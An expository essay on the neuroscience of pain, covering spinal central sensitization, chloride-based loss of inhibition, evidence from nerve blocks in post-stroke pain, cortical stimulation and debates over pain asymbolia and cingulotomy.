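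Researchers usually produce LTP with around 100 pulses a second. This made its relevance to pain doubtful, because C fibres in injured or inflamed tissue tend to fire between one and ten times a second. But two minutes of stimulation at two pulses a second also caused LTP in anaesthetized rats, as did injecting a paw with capsaicin, which makes chillies hot. Drdla and Sandkühler (2008), in *Long-term potentiation at C-fibre synapses by low-level presynaptic activity in vivo*, found that LTP caused by the slower stimulation depends on calcium and on receptors for glutamate and substance P.

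Painfully heating or squeezing the skin caused LTP only in rats whose spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains. Signals from the brain therefore seem to keep such stimuli from strengthening synapses in the dorsal horn. If those signals failed, ordinary injuries might have longer-lasting effects.

Stronger synapses in the dorsal horn don't always increase pain. Fast stimulation strengthened C-fibre synapses on neurons that project to the parabrachial complex. Slow stimulation instead strengthened the synapses on neurons that project to the periaqueductal gray, which can suppress pain as well as increase it. Some nociceptive neurons are themselves inhibitory, so strengthening their responses could reduce pain.

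There is better evidence that some of the neurons in which LTP occurs are involved in hypersensitivity. When researchers selectively killed neurons with substance P receptors in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn, animals still responded normally to brief painful stimuli, but inflammation and nerve injury no longer made them fully hypersensitive. This shows that full hypersensitivity requires these neurons, but not that LTP at their synapses causes it.

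### How touch starts to hurt

The acute form of central sensitization begins with intense activity in many C fibres for tens of seconds. A single pinch isn't enough. Latremoliere and Woolf describe what happens next:

1. The C fibres release glutamate and substance P, which raise the voltage of the spinal neuron. Much of the fast effect of glutamate comes from AMPA receptors, channels that let positively charged ions into the cell.
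2. Glutamate also binds to NMDA receptors, but at the neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks their channels. If the input continues for long enough, the rising voltage drives the magnesium out.
3. Calcium flows in through the open channels and activates several kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins.
4. The kinases make the existing glutamate receptors more effective and cause the cell to put more AMPA receptors into its synapses. They also reduce the potassium currents that normally restrain firing. The same amount of glutamate now has a larger effect.
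5. Inputs that used to be too weak to make the neuron fire can now do so. Some of them come from touch fibres.

Drugs that block NMDA receptors can prevent and reverse central sensitization. Deleting an essential part of the receptor in animals also abolishes the acute form, so the receptor's role is causal.

In slices of rat spinal cord, Naka, Gruber-Schoffnegger and Sandkühler (2013) raised a neuron's voltage through an electrode without stimulating the incoming fibres (*Non-Hebbian plasticity at C-fiber synapses in rat spinal cord lamina I neurons*). Calcium entered the neuron, and this was enough to strengthen its C-fibre synapses. A chemical that binds calcium prevented the strengthening. A spinal neuron that became active for some other reason might therefore strengthen its own pain inputs without any signal from the skin, although this was not shown in a living animal.

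Touch can start to hurt without any new connections, because many nociceptive neurons already receive weak input from touch fibres. As a hypothetical example, suppose such a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and a touch raises it by 6. If the synapse doubles in strength, the same touch raises the voltage by 12 millivolts and the neuron fires. In experiments that support this principle, researchers gave animals drugs that block inhibitory receptors in the spinal cord. Touch fibres then began to activate neurons near the surface of the dorsal horn, and moving just a few hairs produced pain-like behaviour.

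LTP at C-fibre synapses could explain why an injured spot hurts more than before, but not why touch hurts in the surrounding skin. LTP usually strengthens only synapses that were active, and Sandkühler reports that fast stimulation of C fibres increased later responses to C fibres but not to touch fibres. For touch to hurt in the surrounding skin, the change has to spread to synapses that were inactive, or inhibition has to weaken.

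Acute central sensitization usually disappears within hours, as other enzymes remove the phosphate groups and the extra receptors leave the synapse. Longer-lasting changes generally involve new gene activity after inflammation or an injury to a nerve or the spinal cord. Once sensitization has begun, continuing C-fibre activity can also maintain it for days, even if that activity is too weak to have started it.

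*Targeting Spinal Dorsal Horn Sensitisation in Chronic Pain* (Krotov and Kopach, 2026) reviews later research on persistent pain, mostly in rodents. Studies consistently find stronger excitatory synapses, but changes in how easily the neurons fire vary between cell types and studies. After inflammation or nerve injury, excitatory neurons tend to receive stronger excitatory input, and inhibitory neurons tend to receive less. One group of excitatory neurons normally stays almost silent because nearby inhibitory neurons suppress it. Nerve injury weakens that suppression, which lets touch signals pass through this group to the neurons that carry pain signals to the brain.

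Central sensitization can begin as a change in the strength of existing connections, and persistent pain can later involve changes in the connections themselves. Within 30 minutes of the onset of inflammation, neurons in the upper dorsal horn begin to reshape their dendrites, the branches that receive input. In one model of nerve injury, the number of inhibitory terminals falls as hypersensitivity develops. Researchers reduced hypersensitivity by preventing neurons from growing extra dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive many excitatory synapses.

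### How inhibition can reverse

GABA and glycine normally inhibit a neuron by opening channels that let chloride through. Chloride is negatively charged, so when it flows in, the inside of the cell becomes more negative and the cell is less likely to fire. This works only if the chloride concentration inside the cell is low. A transporter called KCC2 keeps it low by carrying chloride out.

*Plasticity of Local Inhibition in the Superficial Dorsal Horn* (Coull, 2005) describes experiments on rats with a constricted sciatic nerve. Neurons in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn had less KCC2 than normal, and chloride accumulated inside them. GABA and glycine could then excite the neurons they normally inhibit. A synapse separated these spinal neurons from the injured nerve in the leg.

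To test whether the loss of KCC2 mattered, Coull and colleagues blocked the transporter or reduced its production in the spinal cords of uninjured rats. This markedly lowered the threshold at which the rats reacted to painful stimuli. So a change in one transporter was enough to make the rats hypersensitive, at least as measured by their reactions.

Coull and colleagues then traced the change in KCC2 to microglia. After the nerve injury, microglia in the spinal cord released a protein called brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), which reduced KCC2 in the neurons. *Ionic Plasticity*, a review of this research, reports that giving rats activated microglia was enough to change GABA's effect from inhibitory to excitatory. According to *Neuropathic pain; what we know and what we should do about it*, blocking BDNF or its receptor reversed both the chloride shift and the rats' pain behaviour.

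The Nernst equation shows how much difference the chloride concentration makes. It gives the reversal potential, the voltage at which there is no net flow of chloride through an open channel:

$$E_{Cl} = -\frac{RT}{F}\,\ln\frac{[Cl^-]_{out}}{[Cl^-]_{in}}$$

Here $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $F$ the Faraday constant. At 37°C, $RT/F$ is about 26.7 millivolts. Opening chloride channels pulls the neuron's voltage towards $E_{Cl}$. If the concentration outside is 120 millimolar (mM) and the neuron rests at −65 millivolts (mV), the results are:

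| Chloride inside | Reversal potential | Effect of GABA on the resting neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mM | −80 mV | Makes it more negative |
| 8 mM | −72 mV | Makes it slightly more negative |
| 10.5 mM | −65 mV | Leaves its voltage unchanged |
| 15 mM | −56 mV | Makes it less negative |

GABA can move the neuron's voltage up to 15 mV further from the firing threshold when the chloride concentration inside the cell is 6 mM, but up to 9 mV closer when it is 15 mM. These concentrations are illustrative, not measurements from Coull's rats, and the calculation ignores the small amount of bicarbonate that also passes through the channels GABA opens.

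GABA can move a neuron closer to firing without making it fire. If the neuron's threshold is −50 mV, GABA can't bring it there when chloride is at 15 mM, and the open channels may even hold it below threshold. GABA could trigger a spike by itself only if chloride rose above about 18.5 mM, but inhibition would already be much weaker at 15 mM. Krotov and Kopach add that the rise in voltage can help drive magnesium out of NMDA receptors, so a loss of inhibition can also strengthen excitation.

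The chloride shift itself doesn't change the wiring. The same neurons release the same transmitter at the same synapses, so a connectome would not show whether those synapses inhibit or excite. An emulation built from wiring alone could therefore model inhibition where there is excitation, or the reverse.

The microglial account doesn't apply to every case. The evidence that BDNF reduces KCC2 comes from male rats. *Sensory neuronal P2RX4 receptors controls BDNF signaling in inflammatory pain* reports that KCC2 also fell within 24 hours of inflammation in the body, with little sign that spinal microglia were active or making BDNF. This supports a role for KCC2 but suggests that more than one process can reduce it. *Neuroimmune regulation of visceral pain* (2026) notes that most evidence on this mechanism still comes from animals.

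### Painful touch in healthy volunteers

Volunteers can report whether a touch hurts, which a rat's reflex can't establish. Robert LaMotte and colleagues injected capsaicin into people's skin. The injection caused intense pain for several minutes and left three overlapping areas of increased sensitivity, which Woolf describes:

| Change in sensation | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Heat hurts more | Close to the injection | 1–2 hours |
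| Light stroking hurts | Extends further out | Several hours |
| Pinprick hurts more | Largest, well beyond the injection | Up to 24 hours |

Numbing the skin before the capsaicin injection prevented the wider tenderness, so the tenderness depended on signals reaching the central nervous system. It also spread past a tight band that stopped circulation in the skin, so it can't have spread simply because blood carried capsaicin or inflammatory chemicals there.

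In 1992 LaMotte, Erik Torebjörk and a colleague tested this more directly. They put an electrode into a nerve and stimulated individual touch fibres, which produced a painless feeling of touch. They then injected capsaicin nearby. If the patch of skin that a fibre served was now in the tender area, stimulating the same fibre hurt, even when that patch was numbed. The painful response to touch lasted about two hours.

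This experiment is very good evidence that a temporary change in the central nervous system can turn an ordinary touch signal into pain, because the volunteers reported feeling pain and the electrode bypassed the skin. It can't show how much of the change was in the spinal cord, because nobody recorded from the volunteers' spinal neurons. Brain scans of other volunteers have shown changes in the cortex and brainstem too. The cord is still the most likely place for at least part of the change, since irritants have similar effects on dorsal horn neurons in rats.

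Researchers have also applied high-frequency electrical stimulation to the skin, modelled on the stimulation that causes LTP in animals. Afterwards, the stimulated skin was more sensitive, and in the unstimulated skin next to it, light touch hurt and pinprick hurt more than before. *Oral application of bulleyaconitine A attenuates morphine tolerance in neuropathic rats* cites such results as evidence that LTP at C-fibre synapses underlies chronic pain. But the tenderness in the neighbouring skin is hard to explain by LTP confined to the stimulated synapses, and fits better with a change that spreads to other inputs.

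Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, reduces this kind of tenderness in volunteers but has little effect on the ordinary sharp pain of a brief stimulus. This agrees with the animal research, although ketamine also acts throughout the brain and can cause hallucinations.

In these experiments, central sensitization made harmless signals painful, but it still required a signal. A volunteer whose skin hurt when stroked would usually have felt nothing there if left alone. Sensitized neurons in animals sometimes fire without a stimulus, which could in principle cause spontaneous pain. But the volunteer studies are much stronger evidence that the nervous system can amplify a signal than that it can create pain without one.

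When Martin Koltzenburg and Torebjörk used mustard oil instead of capsaicin, stroking the skin hurt only while C fibres kept firing at a low level. The C fibres sustained the sensitized state, but other fibres carried the painful touch, so studying only the latter would have missed the source of the sensitization.

### The dispute over fibromyalgia

Woolf argues that central sensitization plays a major part in fibromyalgia, the usual example of nociplastic pain. Many studies have found that people with the condition feel pain at lower levels of pressure, heat, cold and electrical stimulation than other people do, even in places that don't normally hurt. When researchers repeat a stimulus, the patients' pain builds up with less force and slower repetition than in other people, and it takes longer to fade.

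Some evidence for central sensitization goes beyond what patients report. In a comparison of 85 patients with 40 healthy people, the patients' withdrawal reflex needed weaker electrical stimulation to trigger it. In a brain imaging study, patients needed less heat than healthy people to produce the same activity in the thalamus, insula and other regions. Ketamine reduced several kinds of pain in small groups of patients, and pregabalin and duloxetine, which act on the central nervous system, can also help.

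These findings make it likely that something amplifies the patients' pain, but they don't show that it is the spinal process Woolf discovered. Sandkühler warned in 2007 that researchers were using "central sensitization" in two incompatible ways. Some used it for any central change that increases pain, while others, including IASP, used it for stronger responses of nociceptive neurons to their normal input. Unusual sensitivity to pain may count as central sensitization in the first sense, but it doesn't establish the second, and researchers can't routinely record from a patient's dorsal horn to check.

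One test measures how pain builds up when a stimulus is repeated. This build-up resembles wind-up, and researchers often treat an unusually large one as a sign of central sensitization. But in a capsaicin experiment that Woolf himself cites, pinpricks became more painful in the tender area while the rate at which pain built up stayed the same. A person can therefore have central sensitization without an abnormal result on this test, and an abnormal result may have another cause.

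The reflex test is closer to the rat experiment, and a withdrawal reflex does run through the spinal cord, but the brain also influences it through the descending pathways. Van Strien and Hollmann think several of these pathways probably work abnormally in nociplastic pain. A patient's reflex could therefore be too sensitive because the brain is inhibiting the cord less, even if the synapses in the dorsal horn have not changed. Brain scans are also ambiguous, because greater activity in the insula could result from stronger signals from the cord or from stronger processing in the brain.

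Another objection is that signals from the body may sustain the pain. Researchers who injected local anaesthetic into the muscles of people with fibromyalgia concluded that input from the muscles helped maintain the patients' sensitization. This is plausible, since in animals nociceptors in muscle cause longer-lasting central sensitization than those in skin. Doctors might overlook such input if they looked only for visible injury or inflammation.

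Woolf points out that relief from a local anaesthetic doesn't disprove central sensitization. Amplification and continuing input can work together, as they did in the mustard oil experiment, and removing either one might relieve the pain. Woolf also accepts that hypersensitivity alone can't prove central sensitization, because researchers can't measure all the signals arriving from the body.

Recent reviews have not settled the dispute. *Translational validity of quantitative sensory testing in chronic pain neuro-sensitization* (2025) accepts that central sensitization can continue with or without input from the body. Krotov and Kopach go further, calling peripheral and central sensitization a consistent feature of chronic pain whatever its original cause. Yet they rely on dorsal horn experiments done mainly in rodents with inflammation, nerve damage or spinal cord injuries, which can't show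 that the same changes occur in people without these conditions. Häuser and Kosek therefore seem right to warn against equating nociplastic pain with central sensitization.

Fibromyalgia is good evidence that people can have severe pain without an obvious injury, but much weaker evidence that a miscalibrated spinal cord causes the pain. The capsaicin experiments are more useful on the second point because researchers knew what had started the change and could stimulate the same touch fibre before and after it, although the effects last only hours.

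## Whether central pain needs signals from the body

Unlike the tenderness that capsaicin causes, central pain often continues when nothing is touching the painful area. The damaged nervous system may be producing this pain by itself, or it might be turning ordinary signals from the body into pain. Skin, muscles and joints send signals to the spinal cord even at rest, and healthy people barely notice them. Which explanation is right matters for any emulation that has no body to send these signals.

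Haroutounian, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *How central is central poststroke pain?*, compared two explanations for pain after a stroke. The generation hypothesis is that the stroke removes inhibition from the thalamus, and neurons there start firing without any signal from the body. The misreading hypothesis, which the researchers favoured, is that neurons in the brain become so sensitive that they respond to ordinary signals from the body as if the signals were painful.

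Blocking the nerves of a painful arm should help to distinguish between two explanations of central pain. If the brain generates the pain, the pain should continue in a completely numb arm, although touching the arm could no longer make it worse. If the brain misreads signals from the arm, the pain should stop soon after the block takes effect and return as the block wears off.

### The nerve block trial

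Haroutounian and colleagues tried this with eight patients who had definite central post-stroke pain in at least one limb. They injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that stops nerves from firing, around the nerves of a painful limb, using ultrasound to guide the needle. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 before the injection and 30 minutes after. The researchers also tested how the limb responded to touch and temperature.

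After 30 minutes, seven of the eight patients had no pain, and the eighth had less than half as much as before. The median pain rating fell from 6.5 to 0. Touch, heat and cold no longer caused abnormal pain in any of them. The American Pain Society's summary of the trial, *How Central is Central Poststroke Pain?* (2018), reports that the eighth patient was also free of pain at some point during the half hour. Haroutounian and colleagues concluded that the brain is unlikely to generate this pain on its own.

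The fall in pain was statistically significant (P = 0.008). If each patient's pain had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight changing in the same direction would have been 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. So the pain almost certainly did fall, but the P value does not show what caused the fall.

Expectation is one possible reason for the relief. The trial had no comparison group, and both patients and researchers knew what the injection contained, according to the registration reproduced in Syfrah (2014). Numbing a painful arm also gives patients a strong reason to expect relief. Still, a placebo effect would have to be unusually strong to completely remove long-standing pain in seven of eight people, especially pain that most drugs hardly relieve.

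The lidocaine may also have relieved pain by acting outside the blocked nerves. Some of it enters the blood and reaches the brain, where it can calm overactive neurons, and doctors sometimes give it intravenously for neuropathic pain. Haroutounian and colleagues measured lidocaine levels in the patients' blood. But to tell directly how much of the relief came from this lidocaine, they would have had to produce the same blood levels without blocking the painful limb.

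Eight patients are also too few to rule out a minority whose brains generate the pain themselves. If a quarter of all patients were like this, a random group of eight would include none about 10% of the time. The trial tested only limbs, while central post-stroke pain often affects half the body.

### Signals that permit pain without causing it

Even if the relief came entirely from the blocked nerves, it would not follow that the brain was generating nothing. The brain might produce abnormal activity that is too weak to hurt by itself, with ordinary signals from the limb making up the difference. A toy model shows the problem:

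$$P = \max(0,\; g + ks - \theta)$$

Here $P$ is pain, $g$ is activity the brain generates by itself, $s$ is the signal from the limb, $k$ is how strongly the brain amplifies that signal, and $\theta$ is the level above which activity hurts. Suppose $s = 4$ and $\theta = 5$. A complete nerve block sets $s$ to 0.

| Brain | $g$ | $k$ | Pain before block | Pain during block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
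| Misreads signals | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Generates some activity | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Generates all of the pain | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a nerve block can have the same effect on a brain that only misreads signals and on one that generates half of the activity behind the pain. The trial is good evidence against the last row for most of these eight patients, but it can't distinguish between the two rows above it.

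The signals from the limb may also be abnormal. The American Pain Society mentions early animal evidence that an injury to the brain or spinal cord can make sensory nerves elsewhere in the body overactive. If this happens after strokes, the brain might be responding fairly normally to too many signals from these nerves. Something similar may occur in phantom limb pain, which people feel in an arm or leg they have lost. According to *Hyperexcitability of muscle spindle afferents in jaw‐closing muscles in experimental myalgia*, injecting small doses of local anaesthetic into the dorsal root ganglia reduces phantom limb pain. These clusters of sensory neurons' cell bodies lie beside the spinal cord and survive an amputation. Pain that seems to come entirely from the brain can therefore still depend on neurons outside it.

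### Attempts to repeat the result

Adabala, Talawar and Kuma (2020), in *Effect of Low Dose Lignocaine Injection in the Treatment of Post Stroke*, describe a 57-year-old woman whose pain began after a stroke and who rated it 8 out of 10. They injected dilute lidocaine near nerves in her arm and leg three times, three days apart. Her pain fell to 4 for eight hours after the first injection and for a day after the second. After the third, the relief lasted four days. Nobody has yet published a controlled replication.

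This only weakly supports the misreading hypothesis. The pain only halved, and the relief lasted much longer than lidocaine normally blocks a nerve. A temporary break in the signals might have made her brain less sensitive for a while, as Adabala and colleagues suggest, but her pain might also have varied on its own or responded to the attention she received. They don't report testing whether her limbs were numb, and they give two inconsistent figures for the solution's strength, so it isn't clear how much of the input they blocked.

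Other researchers still cite the 2018 trial as the main evidence. *Development of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for central poststroke pain* uses the trial to argue that the brain may misread signals from the body, but wrongly reports that only half of the patients had relief.

A French trial should provide a much better test. According to CenterWatch's *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain*, researchers at two hospitals plan to randomly assign 36 patients to nerve blocks with lidocaine, levobupivacaine (a longer-acting local anaesthetic) or salt water. Each patient has two blocks, 14 days apart, and neither the patients nor the researchers are supposed to know what is in the syringe. Patients rate their pain after 45 minutes and five hours, then daily for two weeks. AI Analytics' entry of the same title listed the trial as still recruiting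 in April 2026, with completion due that September.

Comparing the anaesthetics with salt water will help to show how much of the relief comes from expectation, though patients may guess their treatment from whether the limb goes numb. The salt water also puts no anaesthetic into the blood, so this comparison can't separate an effect on the nerves from an effect on the brain. Timing may help a little with this, because if relief depends on the block, pain should tend to return sooner after lidocaine than after levobupivacaine.

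### Touch and the damaged thalamus in mice

Experiments on mice seem at first to support the idea that a damaged brain can generate pain without signals from the body. In *Functional characterization of a mouse model for central post-stroke pain* (2016), Gritsch, Bali and colleagues caused small bleeds in the ventral posterior thalamus. The mice began to withdraw their paws from lighter touches and more quickly from a very cold plate. Given a choice, they also spent less time than other mice on a plate at 18°C, which is cool but harmless.

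Gritsch and colleagues then tried to stop this by interfering with the pathway below the brain. They silenced many of the pain fibres in the paw with a drug that enters cells through the capsaicin receptor. This made healthy mice less sensitive to touch but did not reverse the hypersensitivity of mice with a damaged thalamus. Killing spinal neurons that respond to substance P also made no difference, whether done four weeks before the bleed or two weeks after. Injecting lidocaine into the damaged thalamus, however, completely reversed the hypersensitivity.

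The hypersensitivity may depend on continuing activity in the lateral thalamus, as the researchers concluded, but that doesn't show that the thalamus generates pain without input. They measured reactions to touch and cold, and a mouse can't react to a touch unless a signal arrives from the skin. Most touch fibres lack the capsaicin receptor, so they were still working, and the brain could still have been processing their signals as pain. The lidocaine injection was also about 17 times the volume of the injection that caused the bleed, so the drug may have spread well beyond the thalamus.

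Fan and colleagues, who prevented similar hypersensitivity by silencing a different group of spinal neurons, also provide evidence for misreading. They identified active neurons by looking for a protein that neurons make after being very active. The thalamic lesion alone hardly changed the number of active neurons in the part of the sensory cortex that represents the hind paw. The number increased greatly only when the researchers touched the paw. But this method could easily miss a change in the timing of spikes, such as bursting, so it can't rule out some abnormal activity at rest.

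### Pain after the spinal cord has been cut

A severed spinal cord comes closer than a nerve block to removing all input from the painful region, and does so permanently. Ronald Melzack and John Loeser's *Phantom body pain in paraplegics* (1978) describes patients who had severe pain below complete injuries of the spinal cord. In some cases, the pain persisted or came back after surgeons removed a whole section of the cord (cordectomy). Melzack and Loeser proposed that neurons above the break had lost their normal input and begun to produce abnormal patterns of activity, which the patients felt as pain in the legs or lower body.

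The brain can produce the feeling of a body part without signals from it. Nearly everyone whose spinal cord is completely severed at chest level feels a phantom lower body. About 95% of people whose arm nerves are blocked with anaesthetic feel a phantom arm, often in a different position from the real one. These phantoms are usually painless, so they don't show that the brain can also produce pain without signals from the body.

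Cordectomy is better evidence than a clinically complete injury, because no fibre can cross a gap where the surgeon has removed the cord. But signals from the body can still reach the brain through nerves that enter the cord above the gap, and through the vagus nerve, which runs from the abdominal organs to the brainstem without passing through the cord. After a spinal injury, the thalamic cells that once represented the legs may respond to touch on the chest or abdomen, so a signal from the chest could be felt as pain in the legs.

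The sympathetic nerves that Falci and colleagues propose as a route around an injury could also bypass the gap. If they do, the part of the cord below the gap may be producing the pain signals, in which case the brain is not generating the pain alone. The eight patients Falci and colleagues operated on felt nothing when doctors tested the painful areas, but they had more pain whenever they had a skin sore, a urinary tract infection or another source of nociception. Some signals from the body evidently affected the pain, although they may have passed the injury through surviving fibres in the cord.

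Doctors have also reported below-level pain that continued under spinal anaesthesia, in which they inject anaesthetic into the fluid around the cord. These reports are hard to interpret because a patient with no feeling in the legs can't say whether the anaesthetic has worked. Takatsuki and Ohtsuka (2012), in *Clinical trial of a method for confirming the effects of spinal anesthesia*, checked reflexes and muscle stiffness instead. These signs disappeared in 39 of 40 people with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck, which confirmed the anaesthesia. But losing leg reflexes shows only that the anaesthetic has reached the lower cord. Pain that continues could still depend on signals entering the cord above the injury, unless the anaesthetic reaches that far.

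Operations for pain suggest that a lasting loss of input can cause pain, even though a temporary loss can relieve it. In a cordotomy, a surgeon cuts the spinothalamic tract, usually to treat cancer pain. According to *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain*, up to 20% of patients develop a new pain from the loss of input about two years after the operation. Blocking the nerves for half an hour can't show how the brain would respond to two years without their signals. In some patients, the brain may at first misprocess signals and only later generate pain without them.

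### Producing pain by stimulating the cortex

Electrical stimulation can test whether brain activity is enough to cause pain when nothing painful is happening to the body. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the cortex of awake patients during epilepsy surgery and never found a pain centre. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes the responses he got from 82 points on the insula in 36 patients. Most were sensations in the stomach or mouth, such as nausea and strange tastes, or movements and feelings such as tingling, numbness and warmth.

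Mazzola and colleagues (2012) reviewed a much larger set of 4,160 stimulations in 164 epilepsy patients, whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in the brain to find where seizures began. Only 60 (1.4%) caused pain, and these were mainly in the posterior insula and parietal operculum. That percentage depends partly on where the doctors placed the electrodes, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole cortex can produce pain. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* also reports that researchers have evoked pain only from the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex, which lies in the operculum.

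Patients describe the pain as burning, stinging, cramping or crushing, according to *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain*. They feel it in particular parts of the body, covering 0.5% to 50% of the skin. So activity in a small part of the cortex can produce pain that has a definite quality and seems to come from a specific place in the body. Together with the results of stimulating the thalamus, this is strong evidence that pain does not require a pain signal from the body.

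The stimulation experiment does not show that a stroke produces the same activity. The patients' nerves were also still sending ordinary signals during the stimulation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the brain could generate pain without any input. Epileptic seizures are a little closer to central pain, because the activity is caused by disease rather than an electrode. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* notes that seizures starting in this part of the cortex can cause sudden pain. A diseased brain can therefore generate pain, at least briefly. But seizures involve intense, synchronized firing, and nobody has shown that similar firing continues for years in people with central pain.

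### An experiment that could decide

A damaged nervous system may generate pain itself in some patients and misread signals from the body as pain in others, or do both in the same patient at different times. The nerve block trial makes it likely that limb pain after a stroke often depends on signals from the limb. Some of the people with severed cords probably have pain that their brain or upper spinal cord generates. We can't infer much about either group from the other, because the stroke patients still had working nerves from the painful limb, while the people with severed cords had lost the normal connection between the limb and the brain.

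A better trial would give each stroke patient two sessions in random order. In one, researchers would inject lidocaine around the nerves of the painful limb and saline around the matching nerves on the healthy side. In the other, they would swap the two. Both sessions would numb a limb and put about the same amount of lidocaine into the blood. If the pain stopped only when the painful limb was numb, neither the drug's effect on the brain nor the general experience of a nerve block could easily explain the relief. The injections would also have to be close enough to the spine to block the dorsal root ganglia, because any pain that continued might otherwise be coming from there.

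Researchers would also need to record from the brain to distinguish misreading from partial generation. Some patients already have electrodes in the thalamus to treat their pain, and a few could have the same two sessions while researchers recorded from individual cells. If abnormal firing stopped along with the pain, signals from the limb were probably driving it. If the firing continued after the pain had gone, the brain may have been generating part of the activity, with the limb's signals making it strong enough to hurt. If both the firing and the pain continued while the limb was completely numb, misreading of signals from the limb could not explain the pain.

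## Whether central pain is pain in the full sense

The IASP definition of pain requires an unpleasant experience, so central pain qualifies only if patients feel something unpleasant. Abnormal firing in the thalamus would not harm patients who felt nothing or didn't mind what they felt.

### What patients report and what they do

According to Lemos and colleagues, people with central post-stroke pain describe it much as other people describe neuropathic pain, including pain from damaged nerves in a limb. Their pain ratings are often high, as in the nerve block trial, but a single number doesn't separate how strong a pain is from how much it bothers someone. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, explained the difference to their patient by comparing a pain's intensity to the volume of a radio and its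 unpleasantness to how disturbing the sound is.

StatPearls' *Central Post-Stroke Pain Syndrome* links undertreated central pain to poor sleep, depression and suicide, but gives no rates. Rates alone wouldn't show that the pain was responsible, because a stroke can cause depression and disturb sleep without causing pain. Researchers would need to compare stroke patients who have central pain with equally disabled stroke patients who don't.

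Individual cases connect the pain to suffering more directly. Edinger's patient Frau R killed herself because of her pain, as did a patient in an early case of operculo-insular pain that Feinstein and colleagues mention. Most of the spinal patients whom Falci and colleagues treated gave up some healthy sensation for relief, which suggests that the pain distressed them.

Brain scans are less helpful. Lemos and colleagues describe one patient with pain after a parietal stroke. When a harmless stimulus hurt, the patient's insula and somatosensory cortex became more active, but several other areas that are usually active during pain did not. They suggest that pain after a stroke may feel different from other chronic pain. They may be right, but they studied only one patient, and the stroke itself may have changed which areas could respond. Van Strien and Hollmann argue that each experience of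 pain has its own pattern of brain activity, so the absence of a typical pattern doesn't show that the patient wasn't in pain.

The patients' reports and choices are therefore much better evidence than the scans. They make it very likely that central pain is suffering, at least in the people who seek treatment for it.

### Pain that people do not mind

The sensation of pain and its unpleasantness usually occur together, but some brain damage seems to separate them. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or hit her. She never pulled her arm back forcefully or tried to get away. Doctors call this condition pain asymbolia, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases.

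In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues published the most careful study. They squeezed the calves and Achilles tendons of six patients, pricked them, applied painful heat and threatened them with slaps and needles, according to Griffith and Kind (2023) in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*. None of the patients groaned or became angry, and some laughed. But Bain (2014) points out in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that their hearts sped up and they sweated, as other people do in pain.

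Berthier's team also gave three of the patients increasingly strong electric shocks. The patients first called the shocks painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. The range between the first painful and first intolerable shocks was more than 600% greater in the patients. They seemed to recognize pain at roughly the usual intensity, but the shocks had to be much stronger before they wanted them to stop.

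The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded in 2007 that patients with asymbolia have pain without painfulness. On his view, asymbolia removes the emotional part of pain, which makes it unpleasant and moves people to act, but leaves the sensory part, which includes its location and strength.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Colin Klein argues that Grahek misdescribed the condition and that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies in general. This explains why they also ignored threats that had not yet hurt them. One man recognized the horn of a lorry bearing down on him and still didn't move. Bain agrees that the patients have lost this care, but thinks the loss also makes their pain less unpleasant. Otherwise it is hard to see why they don't even wince, or why they say the pain doesn't bother them.

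Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain at all. When Schilder and Stengel asked the woman whether a prick had hurt, she said yes, but that she didn't know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt. In a later group of ten patients, five recovered from asymbolia as they regained the ability to understand language. Two others remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they hadn't felt it.

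Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are rare and ambiguous, but reply that some of the patients had no language problems and did describe what they felt as pain. They add that patients who never call anything painful may have been wrongly diagnosed. That suggestion is reasonable, but it makes the evidence partly circular, since a doctor who requires reports of pain before diagnosing asymbolia will find that people with asymbolia report pain.

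Duval and Klein also cite morphine, since some people who receive it say that their pain is still there but no longer matters to them. Klein had this experience at 13, after breaking an ankle. Reports from people on large doses of morphine have obvious weaknesses, but they are much more common than reports of asymbolia and don't depend on damaged language areas. Together, the cases make it fairly likely that someone can feel pain without suffering from it, whichever philosopher is right about asymbolia.

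All six of Berthier's patients had lesions in the insula or the parietal operculum, where strokes can also cause severe central pain. Damage to roughly the same region can apparently leave one person indifferent to pain and another in severe pain. The difference may depend on which connections survive. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that asymbolia results from cutting the connection between the secondary somatosensory cortex and areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala. But Feinstein and colleagues note that the lesions in Berthier's patients extended beyond the insula, and that no later study had found asymbolia after insular damage.

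### The cingulate cortex and a man called Roger

Surgeons have tried to produce a similar separation on purpose. In a cingulotomy, they make lesions in the cingulate region of both hemispheres to relieve pain that nothing else has controlled. *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain* says the operation aims to relieve the anxiety, depression and suffering that accompany chronic pain, and reports that it leaves the perception of painful stimuli intact. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* cites a pooled series in which 149 of 224 patients (67%) had significant relief. Among patients followed for at least three months, a little over half did.

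These results are weaker than they look. Feinstein and colleagues report that most of the early studies had no proper comparison group, and in a more recent one most patients still had significant pain a year later. Only two studies had carefully measured how a patient responded to painful heat or cold after the operation. In both, the patient rated the pain as stronger and more unpleasant than before, the opposite of what one would expect if the cingulate cortex produced the unpleasantness.

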